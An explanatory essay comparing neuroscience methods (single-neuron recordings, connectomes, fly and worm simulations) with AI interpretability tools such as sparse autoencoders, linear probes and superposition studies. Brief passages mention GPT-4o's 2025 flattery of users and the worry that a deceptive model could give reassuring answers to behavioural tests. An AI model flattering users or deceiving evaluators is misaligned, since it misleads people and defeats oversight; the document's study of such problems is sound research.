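The method is harder to use on language models because words can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) instead swaps one token at a time, favouring changes that raise a unit's activation without turning the text into gibberish. One unit in the open model Pythia-12B responded strongly to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and even the misspelling "exmaple", which would be hard to find by searching ordinary text. But many other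 prompts activated the same unit more weakly, so calling it "the example unit" describes only its strongest responses. According to *ADAPT* (2026), which presents a newer method of this kind, the standard approach is still to search a large collection of texts for the passages that activate a feature most.

### Networks that outsiders cannot open

Of Olah's advantages, the ability to study the same network has weakened the most. Anyone could download InceptionV1, but the companies behind many of the strongest language models keep the weights secret. Their own researchers still have all of Olah's advantages, while everyone else has to trust results they cannot repeat. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) found that even outside auditors of leading AI systems had mostly been limited to sending queries and observing the outputs. With only that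 access, an outsider can see less of a model's inner workings than a neuroscientist with one electrode can see of a brain's. Access to the weights and activations would let auditors interpret a model more thoroughly, attack it more effectively and test what further training does to it.

Some companies do publish their weights, and researchers anywhere can use Google DeepMind's tools on the same Gemma models. The advantage Olah describes therefore holds for those models. But Google DeepMind notes that some behaviours appear only in larger models, so findings about an open model may not apply to a larger one whose weights are secret.

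Published weights also do not include a record of how the model was trained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their models. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential developers of open models, averaged 30. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it before. They cannot settle this by inspecting the weights, because the training examples are not stored there in any readable form.

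### Crude electrodes in rats

Quintin Pope drew almost the opposite lesson from neuroscience in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, a 2021 post. He asks readers to imagine that an alien gives them AI agents that work roughly like neural networks. Nobody can pause or copy the agents, and no two are the same. Researchers have only 1960s technology and can put at most ten electrodes into each agent, all much bigger than the circuits they are meant to measure. Most people would expect the researchers to learn very little.

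Yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, neuroscientists in much the same position, discovered that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward and changed the rat's behaviour. Robert Heath reported similar results in people in 1963, and the method has worked in every vertebrate that researchers have tried it on. Pope infers that brains may be much easier to interpret than the artificial networks of 2021, at least at a coarse level.

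Pope suggests several reasons. Each neuron connects to only a small share of the others, and widespread activity uses energy, so the brain benefits from keeping each computation in one place. Some training methods encourage artificial networks to spread computations out. In dropout, the training program switches off a random selection of units, perhaps 10%, at each step. A network that kept the concept of a tree in one unit would lose it 10% of the time, but one that spread it over three units would lose all three only 0.1% of the time. Pope also admits that neuroscientists have had longer to work on the problem, and that some of their results are probably less impressive than they look. He remains optimistic about AI because engineers could try to make networks interpretable, while evolution never selected brains for that.

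Pope leaves out two advantages of the rat experiments. Rats have brains similar to one another's because they have similar genes, and a rat's behaviour soon shows whether it wants more of something. Since 2021, researchers have also found comparable places in language models where they can intervene to change behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

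In the discussion of Pope's post, one reader distinguished "ersatz" interpretability from real interpretability. As an example of the ersatz kind, engineers could train a classifier to guess from an AI's activations whether it was thinking about blueberries. The guesses would be useful but sometimes wrong. Fully understanding the AI might be impossible, just as most people could never grasp some of the concepts that the physicist Edward Witten uses in string theory. Pope replied that the two kinds lie on a spectrum, with better explanations covering more of the factors that decide what a system does. That seems right, but knowing where the brain's reward sites are would then rank low on the spectrum, because it shows an experimenter where to apply a current without explaining how the brain works out what is rewarding.

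### Access, mechanism and prediction

Olah and Pope are partly talking about different things. Most of Olah's list concerns access to a system's parts, while Pope's best evidence concerns predicting what a system will do when somebody interferes with it. Neither is the same as a correct account of the mechanism, meaning how the parts produce the behaviour.

| System | Access to the parts | Account of the mechanism | Prediction of behaviour |
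|---|---|---|---|
| Rat brain, 1953 | A few crude electrodes | Almost none | Current in certain places acts as a reward |
| Network that adds modulo 113 | Complete | A short formula | The formula gives the answer |
| Large open language model | Complete | Fragments | Exact only by running the model |
| Secret language model, seen from outside | Inputs and outputs only | Almost none | Rough, from earlier behaviour |

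Even a correct account of one mechanism may predict little about a model's behavior. Amodei describes a circuit, or set of connected parts, that helps a model name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates the feature for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". This explains the answer to that question, but the model may use other circuits when the question is worded differently.

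People can also predict and correct behaviour without knowing the mechanism. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its answers, and the company fixed the problem by changing its later training and its standing instructions. Potts says that, as far as the public knows, nobody traced the flattery to particular weights or activations. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks today, he says, he would rely mainly on tests of behaviour, but he would also invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. Amodei thinks behavioural tests are least reliable for detecting deception, because a deceptive model could give reassuring answers. He compares relying on them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

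## Recordings of single neurons and single units

The first of Olah's six advantages was that researchers can record every unit in an artificial network. Neuroscientists can usually record only a tiny sample of a brain's neurons, and in people they rarely get to choose which ones. Most recordings of single human neurons come from patients with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons place electrodes in the brain for a week or so to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the electrode tips pick up spikes from nearby neurons while the patients look at pictures on a laptop.

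### How much of a brain researchers can record

For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients in 21 sessions. They picked up 993 signals, or about 47 per session. Of these, 343 came from single neurons. Each of the others mixed the spikes of several neighbouring cells that the researchers could not separate. For *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) picked up 1,415 signals in 17 patients, 756 of them from single neurons, and followed them through whole nights.

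Newer probes record more neurons with each insertion. A Neuropixels probe is a thin silicon needle with hundreds of recording sites along its length. In 2023, Matthew Leonard and colleagues used these probes during brain surgery to record 685 neurons at nine sites in the cortex while patients listened to speech.

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience laboratories, has used these probes on a much larger scale in mice. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12 laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task and inserted probes 699 times, reaching 279 brain areas. They collected 621,733 signals. The abstract describes all of them as neurons, but only 75,708 passed the tests for a single, well-isolated cell, or about 108 per insertion. Most recordings used two probes at once, so the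 researchers typically had about 216 well-isolated neurons at a time, or three in every million of a mouse's roughly 70 million. The map combines the results from all 139 mice. It can show what kinds of signals each area carries, but most of the neurons in it come from different animals.

In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) present a Neuropixels probe with 1,536 recording channels, four times as many as its predecessor. They used two of these probes in a mouse to record from more than 20 brain regions.

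Microscopes can capture a far larger share of a small, transparent brain. In 2013 Misha Ahrens and colleagues recorded more than 80% of the neurons in a zebrafish larva, using a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell. But they imaged the brain only about once a second, too slowly to separate individual spikes, which last a millisecond.

| What researchers record | How much at one time | Size of the whole |
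|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy patient, 2005 | About 47 signals | About 86 billion neurons |
| Mouse with two probes, 2025 | About 216 well-isolated neurons | About 70 million neurons |
| Zebrafish larva, 2013 | Over 80% of neurons, about once a second | About 100,000 neurons |
| Artificial network | Every unit, exactly | Up to many millions of units |

Even with a complete record, researchers have to work out what the activity of each cell or unit means. The obvious first step is to look for the inputs that make it respond.

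### One person, in pictures and in writing

Quian Quiroga and colleagues began each search by showing a patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. They then showed the same patient three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response. They counted a response only if it exceeded background firing by five standard deviations, which rules out nearly all ordinary fluctuations.

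One neuron in the hippocampus fired about five spikes for each of the seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It was almost silent for everything else, including photographs of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. A face and a string of letters share no simple visual pattern, so this neuron seems to have been responding to who the person was.

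Of the 993 signals, only 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to varied views of the same person, building, animal or object. Eight responded to both a picture and the matching name. One signal, which came from several cells, responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to a Baha'i temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The two buildings look somewhat alike, which might explain this, but the signal also responded to the words "Sydney Opera".

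Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea that the brain has one cell for each person we know, although these results are often described that way. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and each neuron responds to just one. Then 94 pictures would trigger a response in about one neuron in 100, or one neuron every two sessions. The researchers found about six responding signals per session. The excess is partly because they chose pictures that each patient was likely to know well, and because many signals came from more than one cell. But most of these neurons probably respond to several things, of which the patient saw only one. Eight of the 51 did respond to two different people or things.

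Niediek and colleagues show that these neurons are active during recall as well as when patients see pictures. They found 86 signals that responded to exactly one picture and to its written name, and they wrote each patient a short story about the things their neurons responded to. When patients later recalled the story, the matching neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before the picture appeared, so the patients' own memory must have triggered the firing. Neurons for things in the story also fired together during deep sleep, though not in the order of the story. The researchers had excluded 25 signals that responded to more than one picture, so the one-to-one match between neurons and things is partly a result of how they chose the cells.

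*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports a very similar finding in CLIP, an artificial network from OpenAI that learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. One of its units responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, spiders, and pictures of the word "spider". CLIP had no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but its unit for the television series *Friends* responded to her. Another unit responded to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to people who had worked with him. Over 90% of the images that activated it very strongly were related to Trump.

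CLIP represented most of the people it could recognise with a combination of units, rather than a separate unit for each person. The same seemed to be true of some places. According to OpenAI's account of the work, CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but the researchers searched hard for a San Francisco unit and could not find one. They had access to every unit in the network, so they did not miss it by recording too few, as a neuroscientist with 47 signals might have.

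The striking similarity between the two discoveries is limited to what activates the cells and units. CLIP often failed to distinguish a written word from the thing it names. When Goh and colleagues put the word "iPod" over a picture of a meerkat eight times, CLIP rated the picture 95.5% likely to be an iPod. A person whose neuron responds to both Halle Berry and her name does not mistake the name for the actress, so the rest of the brain distinguishes the two, however it uses that neuron's signal.

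### Neurons and units that respond to several things

Many neurons respond to combinations of things rather than to a single subject, a property called mixed selectivity. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi, Earl Miller and colleagues found many such neurons in recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. The neurons were in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning and for holding things in mind. A neuron might fire for a certain picture, but only if it came first and only in one version of the task.

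A neuroscientist who looked for the "first picture" neuron or the "task" neuron would therefore find confusing responses, even though the neurons as a group carried the information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that details of the task could still be worked out from the remaining neurons together after excluding those that were individually selective.

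Mixing also makes a group of neurons more useful to the cells that receive its signals. Suppose one neuron fires for blue and another for squares, and the monkey gets a reward for anything that is blue or square but not both. This is XOR again, and a single threshold unit that receives only those two signals cannot compute it. Now add a mixed neuron that fires only for blue squares. A threshold unit can then calculate

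blue + square − 2 × (blue square)

which is 1 when exactly one of the two is present and 0 otherwise. The mixed neuron does the job of h₂ in the three-unit network.

The benefit of mixed neurons grows quickly with the number of facts. Four yes-or-no facts allow 65,536 rules for when to respond. A threshold unit that receives one pure signal for each fact can follow only 1,882 of them. It can follow them all if it also receives signals from a mixed neuron for every combination of facts. MIT's *Complex brain function depends on flexibility* reports that in a computer model, a brain without mixed neurons could learn only a handful of tasks. In the recordings, the variety that mixing gives to the group's activity collapsed when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that this variety matters for behaviour.

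Practice may reduce the need for mixing. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes recordings of 376 neurons in two monkeys that learned an XOR rule about colours and shapes, much like the one above. As the monkeys learned this one task, the neurons' combined activity came to vary in fewer independent ways. Rich mixing may be most useful when an animal doesn't yet know which combinations will matter.

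Artificial units can also be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things, often with no obvious connection between them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions units in vision networks that respond to both poetry and dice. Goh and colleagues judged that, in a sample of 50 CLIP units, 76% had a single understandable theme, 18% were polysemantic, and 6% made no sense to them. Amodei and his colleagues found that units with a clear meaning are much rarer in language models.

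A unit can be polysemantic because the network represents each feature as a combination of units instead of a single unit. Suppose two units store two features, poetry and dice. Poetry sets both units to 0.71, and dice sets the first to 0.71 and the second to −0.71. The first unit then responds equally to poetry and dice. Both features can still be recovered, because adding the two activations isolates poetry and subtracting the second from the first isolates dice. A researcher who examines one unit at a time will miss these combinations.

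### Three features in two units

Superposition, the storing of more features than there are units, is a harder problem. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network had to squeeze a list of features, x, into a smaller number of units, h, and then recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, and Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. ReLU is a common unit function that turns negative numbers into 0.

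Suppose we have three features, A, B and C, and two units. We can draw the activations of the two units as a point on a page, with the first unit's activation as the horizontal position and the second's as the vertical. We draw each feature as an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart.

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

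The first unit has the same activation for B as for C, so nobody could tell them apart by recording it alone. To read out a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's row and adds the results. With b set to 0, this gives:

| Active features | Readouts for A, B and C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
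| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, setting the negative numbers to zero recovers it perfectly. With two active, the network still identifies the right ones, but at half strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel and the network recovers none of them.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active in only about 1% of the cases in which any are. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. When they gave a network five features and two units, and the features were often active, it stored the two most important features and ignored the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. Networks without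 the ReLU step never stored more features than they had units.

Larger networks have much more room for superposition. At most two arrows on a page can be at right angles to each other, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of arrows that are nearly at right angles and so barely interfere. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks, and that they had no satisfactory definition of a feature. One definition they considered was a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a unit of its own, but this is hard to check if no such network exists.

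### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that a network's activations are sums of a few such arrows from a large collection. Let a be the list of activations that a language model produces at one of its layers. The autoencoder has a dictionary with many more entries than a has numbers. It first calculates how active each entry is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Each entry also has an arrow, dᵢ. The autoencoder tries to rebuild the activations from the arrows of the active entries:

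â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all the weights, including the constants b and c, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The bars mean the length of an arrow. The first part of the loss is the error in rebuilding a. The second part is a penalty for every active entry, weighted by a number λ that the researchers choose. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the arrows very long and the values of f very small.

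The example of three features in two units shows why the penalty helps. A dictionary with arrows for A, B and C can rebuild any one of them with a penalty of 1λ. A dictionary with arrows pointing right, left, up and down can also rebuild them, but B then needs 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", for a penalty of 1.37λ. Training therefore favours the dictionary that contains the true features.

But the penalty can also favour the wrong description. When A and B are both active, the correct description incurs a penalty of 2λ. An extra entry whose arrow points along the sum of A and B would incur only 1λ. If the two often occur together, the autoencoder may create an entry for the pair. The dictionary it learns therefore depends partly on the size of the penalty, the number of entries and which things often occur together in the training text.

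### What the method found in a commercial model

Earlier work had applied the method to much smaller models, and nobody knew whether it would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token.

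Many entries had a clear meaning. The one for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Another responded to mistakes in code in more than one programming language, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Few of these entries would have been visible in single units. For 82% of them, even the best-matching unit had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the entry, where 1 would be a perfect match.

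The dictionaries were also incomplete. About 65% of the entries in the largest one were never active in a test on 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million working features. The active entries accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. As with CLIP and San Francisco, the method missed some of the model's knowledge. Claude could name every borough of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

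### Doubts about the dictionaries

If a dictionary lists the features that a model uses, two dictionaries for the same model should agree. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from the open model Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. The resulting dictionaries, with about 131,000 entries each, shared only about 30% of their features.

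Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study that makes this look less damaging. Individual features varied from run to run, but the spaces they covered were stable. Similarly, you can describe a position on a map by how far it is to the north and east, or to the north-east and south-east, and both pairs of directions cover the same map. The autoencoders may reliably find which part of the activations matters without finding a unique way to divide it up. That would still be a serious limitation for claims that a model contains a feature for deception, for example, because another dictionary might divide deception differently or merge it with something else.

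Thomas Heap and colleagues raised a different doubt in 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models could do nothing useful, yet their features scored about as well as those of the trained models on a standard automatic test of interpretability. A random network's activations still differ from word to word when it receives real text, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to "Tuesday". Being able to label a feature therefore does not show that training produced it. Features in the random models tended to be tied to particular tokens, whereas trained models also had more abstract ones, so a feature for mistakes in code is better evidence of learning than a feature for a single word.

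A third test asked whether the features were useful. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. They compared sparse autoencoders with a much simpler tool, the linear probe, which takes labelled examples and learns one list of weights, w:

score = w · a + b

If the score is above zero, the probe classes the request as harmful. The probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of requests missing from their training examples. A detector based on the single best sparse autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. A detector that combined about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

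This was a fair test on a practical task, and the autoencoders did worse than the probes. However, a probe can find only what a researcher already knows to look for and can label, while an autoencoder's dictionary may contain something nobody expected. The two methods are therefore alternatives for detecting harmful requests, but not for exploring an unfamiliar model.

Researchers were still using sparse autoencoders in 2026, but with lower expectations. Google DeepMind included them in the tools it released for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, despite the team's disappointing results earlier that year. Hu and colleagues, writing in November 2026, list sparse autoencoders among the field's main methods and describe newer work that links their features into circuits. They also warn that activations can be divided into features in more than one way, and recommend treating the choice of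 what to study, whether units, features or whole populations, as a hypothesis to test.

### Information that may not be used

The mouse map shows how easy it is to read too much into recordings. Each mouse turned a small wheel to move a striped pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre, and a correct turn earned a drop of water. For each brain region, Meshulam and colleagues trained a simple formula to estimate variables such as the wheel's speed and whether the mouse had been rewarded from the neurons' spikes. This worked for wheel speed in 163 of 201 regions, and for reward in nearly all of them.

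Some of this success had nothing to do with the task. Recordings drift slowly, for instance because a probe shifts in the brain, and this drift can match a slow change in the experiment by chance. The researchers therefore also tried to "decode" made-up sequences of patterns that the mouse had never seen, and counted only the accuracy above that baseline. The random networks of Heap and colleagues are a similar control for language models, since they show how much a method finds when there is nothing to learn.

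Other signals were real but hard to interpret. The mice chose correctly about 81% of the time, so a formula that seems to detect the pattern's position may instead be detecting the turn the mouse is about to make. When Meshulam and colleagues compared trials that differed in only one respect, the pattern's position affected 0.5% of neurons and the upcoming choice affected 4%. After a reward, activity across the brain rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the mouse's licking, so much of what looks like a signal about success may reflect the licking.

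Even a signal that passes all these checks may play no part in what the animal or model does. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision, where researchers can use activity in many brain areas to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but the activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will classify it. Language models likewise encode grammatical facts that they don't need for the task they were trained on. And neuroscientists have sometimes silenced a region whose neurons closely followed an animal's decisions and found that the animal still decided almost as well as before.

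## Wiring diagrams of brains and the weights of artificial networks

Recordings show when a neuron is active but not which other neurons made it active. To trace that, neuroscientists use a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons in all or part of a nervous system. Olah considered the weights of an artificial network more informative than any connectome.

### From 302 neurons to a whole fly

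John White and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986, covering all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) reports that the work took a decade and that skilled researchers traced the neurons with felt-tip pens on printed electron microscope images. The steps are much the same today. Researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, image each slice, and follow every neuron from one image to the next. Artificial networks now do most of the tracing, and people correct their mistakes.

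In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Maps of mammalian brains still cover only fragments. As part of the MICrONS project, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues had already mapped a similar volume of human cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy.

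| Map | Published | Cells | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | About 7,000 |
| Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | 2024 | About 57,000, including glia | About 150 million |
| Female fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | Over 50 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, about 1 mm³ | 2025 | About 60,000 excitatory neurons | About 500 million |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | Over 166,000 neurons | 125 million |

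The mouse map has an unusual advantage because researchers had also recorded more than 70,000 neurons in the same piece of cortex while the mouse watched videos, as *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes. They can therefore compare what a neuron responds to with how it is connected.

Two maps from 2026 join the fly's brain to its nerve cord, the equivalent of our spinal cord, so researchers can follow a path from a sensory neuron to the neurons that move a leg. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the male map in the table, the largest so far by number of neurons. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) describes a map of a female with about 160,000 neurons. Correcting the automatic tracing took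 155 people a total of 38.6 years of work.

Even a map like this has gaps. The program used to detect synapses missed about 22% of them, and about 13% of those it reported were not real. Bates and colleagues had identified the cells on both sides of only 18% of the synapses. But the patterns of connections they found between cell types closely matched those in other fly maps, so the gaps probably do not distort the overall picture much.

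### What the images leave out

An electron microscope shows where a synapse is, but not how strongly it affects the receiving cell. Suppose a threshold unit has two inputs and fires when their weighted sum reaches 1.

| Weights | The unit fires when |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | At least one input is on |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Both inputs are on |
| 1 and −1 | Only the first input is on |

A diagram that shows only what connects to what is the same in all three cases.

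Fly researchers estimate the strength of a connection by counting its synapses. They estimate its sign from the neurotransmitter, which a program predicts from the images. Both estimates can be wrong. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) give the example of two large cells called APL, which make 22,926 synapses onto the cells that a fly uses to learn about smells. In a real fly, APL inhibits those cells so that only a few of them respond to each smell. The program predicted the wrong neurotransmitter, so in a simulation based on the map, APL excites them.

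Fly maps made in this way also leave out electrical synapses. No wiring diagram shows which neuromodulators are present, although these can change the rhythm of a crab's stomach circuit.

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a stomach circuit in crabs and lobsters, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. Roughly 450,000 versions produced a rhythm like the one in real animals, and some of these rhythms were almost identical even though the synapse strengths behind them were very different. So a neuroscientist who knows the wiring and the rhythm still cannot work out the synapse strengths, and two healthy animals may have different ones.

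Something similar happens in models of fly vision. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built 50 models using the wiring from a connectome, and trained the connection strengths it lacked until the models could detect motion. Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that two groups of these models did the task about equally well, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316. But one type of cell preferred opposite directions of motion in the two groups, so the wiring and the task together did not determine what that cell does.

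### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Worms offer the most direct test of how far wiring predicts activity. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms whose neurons become active under a beam of light and glow when calcium enters them. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

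They found a reliable response in 1,310 pairs, or 6%. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other than neurons without one. But in many directly connected pairs, activating the first neuron consistently had no effect on the second.

One possible explanation is that signals also reach a neuron by indirect routes, which might cancel the direct signal. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, with connection strengths based on synapse counts and signs based on which genes each neuron uses. Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger real one, but overall the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

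They then had a computer find the best-fitting strengths and signs for the existing connections. The fit improved but was still poor, so missing strengths and signs were not the only problem. Some neurons responded strongly to others with no direct connection to them, apparently because neuropeptides carried the signal outside the synapses. The anatomy predicted responses somewhat better in mutant worms that lack much of this signalling.

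The experiment was limited because the engineered worms were less active than normal ones and the test for a response was so strict that many pairs counted as neither connected nor unconnected. Even so, the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

### A simulated fly brain

A simulation of the fly brain did much better on a narrower test. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave each of about 127,000 neurons the same simple rule. When a neuron fires, the voltage of each neuron it connects to changes in proportion to

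W × number of synapses × (+1 or −1)

The sign of each connection depends on the predicted neurotransmitter. Some of these signs were guesses. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that the model treated all neurons releasing dopamine, octopamine or serotonin as excitatory. W is the effect of a single synapse and is the same throughout the brain. It was the model's only free parameter, since the other values came from earlier measurements and models. The voltage leaks back towards its resting level, but if it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets.

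When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model and checked whether MN9, a neuron that helps lift the proboscis, fired. It fired in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs with the strengths shuffled.

They also used the model to predict the effect of activating each of 106 cell types, then tested the predictions by activating the cells with light in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and ten of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would do nothing, four had some effect. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Predicting "nothing" every time would have scored 87%, because most of the types do nothing, so it is more impressive that the model found ten of the 14 types that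 worked, with only one false alarm.

Some of the model's errors arise because every neuron in it is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that would normally be active has no effect. In a real fly, activating a cell type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, probably because Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory cell and so stops that cell from suppressing the neurons that move the proboscis. In the model, the second cell is already silent, so inhibiting it doesn't make the proboscis extend.

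Minnick and colleagues used the same rule and settings on the map of the brain and nerve cord. They tested 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known, and wrote down in advance what would count as a success. Seven passed in full. Pathways usually worked if they supplied at least 2% of the input to their target. One failed pathway runs from the giant fibre, which triggers a fly's emergency take-off, to a motor neuron. The map contains only 13 chemical synapses there, about 0.5% of the motor neuron's input, because in a real fly the signal also crosses electrical synapses. When the researchers added a connection to stand in for the electrical synapses, the pathway worked.

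This may explain much of the difference between the worm and the fly. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested strong, short pathways from taste to movement, and asked whether there would be a response. Randi and colleagues tested most pairs of neurons in the head and compared the size of each response. Wiring seems to predict reflexes well but the rest of a nervous system's activity poorly.

### Flies with virtual bodies

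In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), the company's chief executive claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a simulation built from the connectome and a simple neuron model.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account, in which the company connected the brain model by Shiu, who now works there, to an existing simulation of a fly's body. A few neurons in the brain model send commands such as "forward" or "groom", and separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. The activity of the visual system was "somewhat 'decorative'", because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

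The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the video would look much the same if a few rules replaced the brain model: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. This seems right, so the video provides hardly any evidence about the connectome.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The walking came entirely from the training, and Brunton and colleagues thought a randomly connected network would have served just as well as the worm's. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu accepts that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggests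 calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

A useful simulation therefore needs a comparison with a wrongly wired version of the same model. Minnick and colleagues put their own untrained model in a virtual body, where it searched for 32 odour sources among obstacles. They compared it with a rewired version in which each neuron had the same number of connections, with the same signs, but to different neurons.

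| Version | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired | 18% |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, which handles odours | 11% |
| Random walk | 7% |
| Leg commands from the real wiring, replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The same two fixed rules linked brain and body in the real and rewired versions, so those rules alone cannot explain the difference. But activating a steering neuron on one side makes the simulated fly turn away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The simulation can evidently find food even when one of its parts works backwards, so its success does not confirm that each part works as it does in a real fly.

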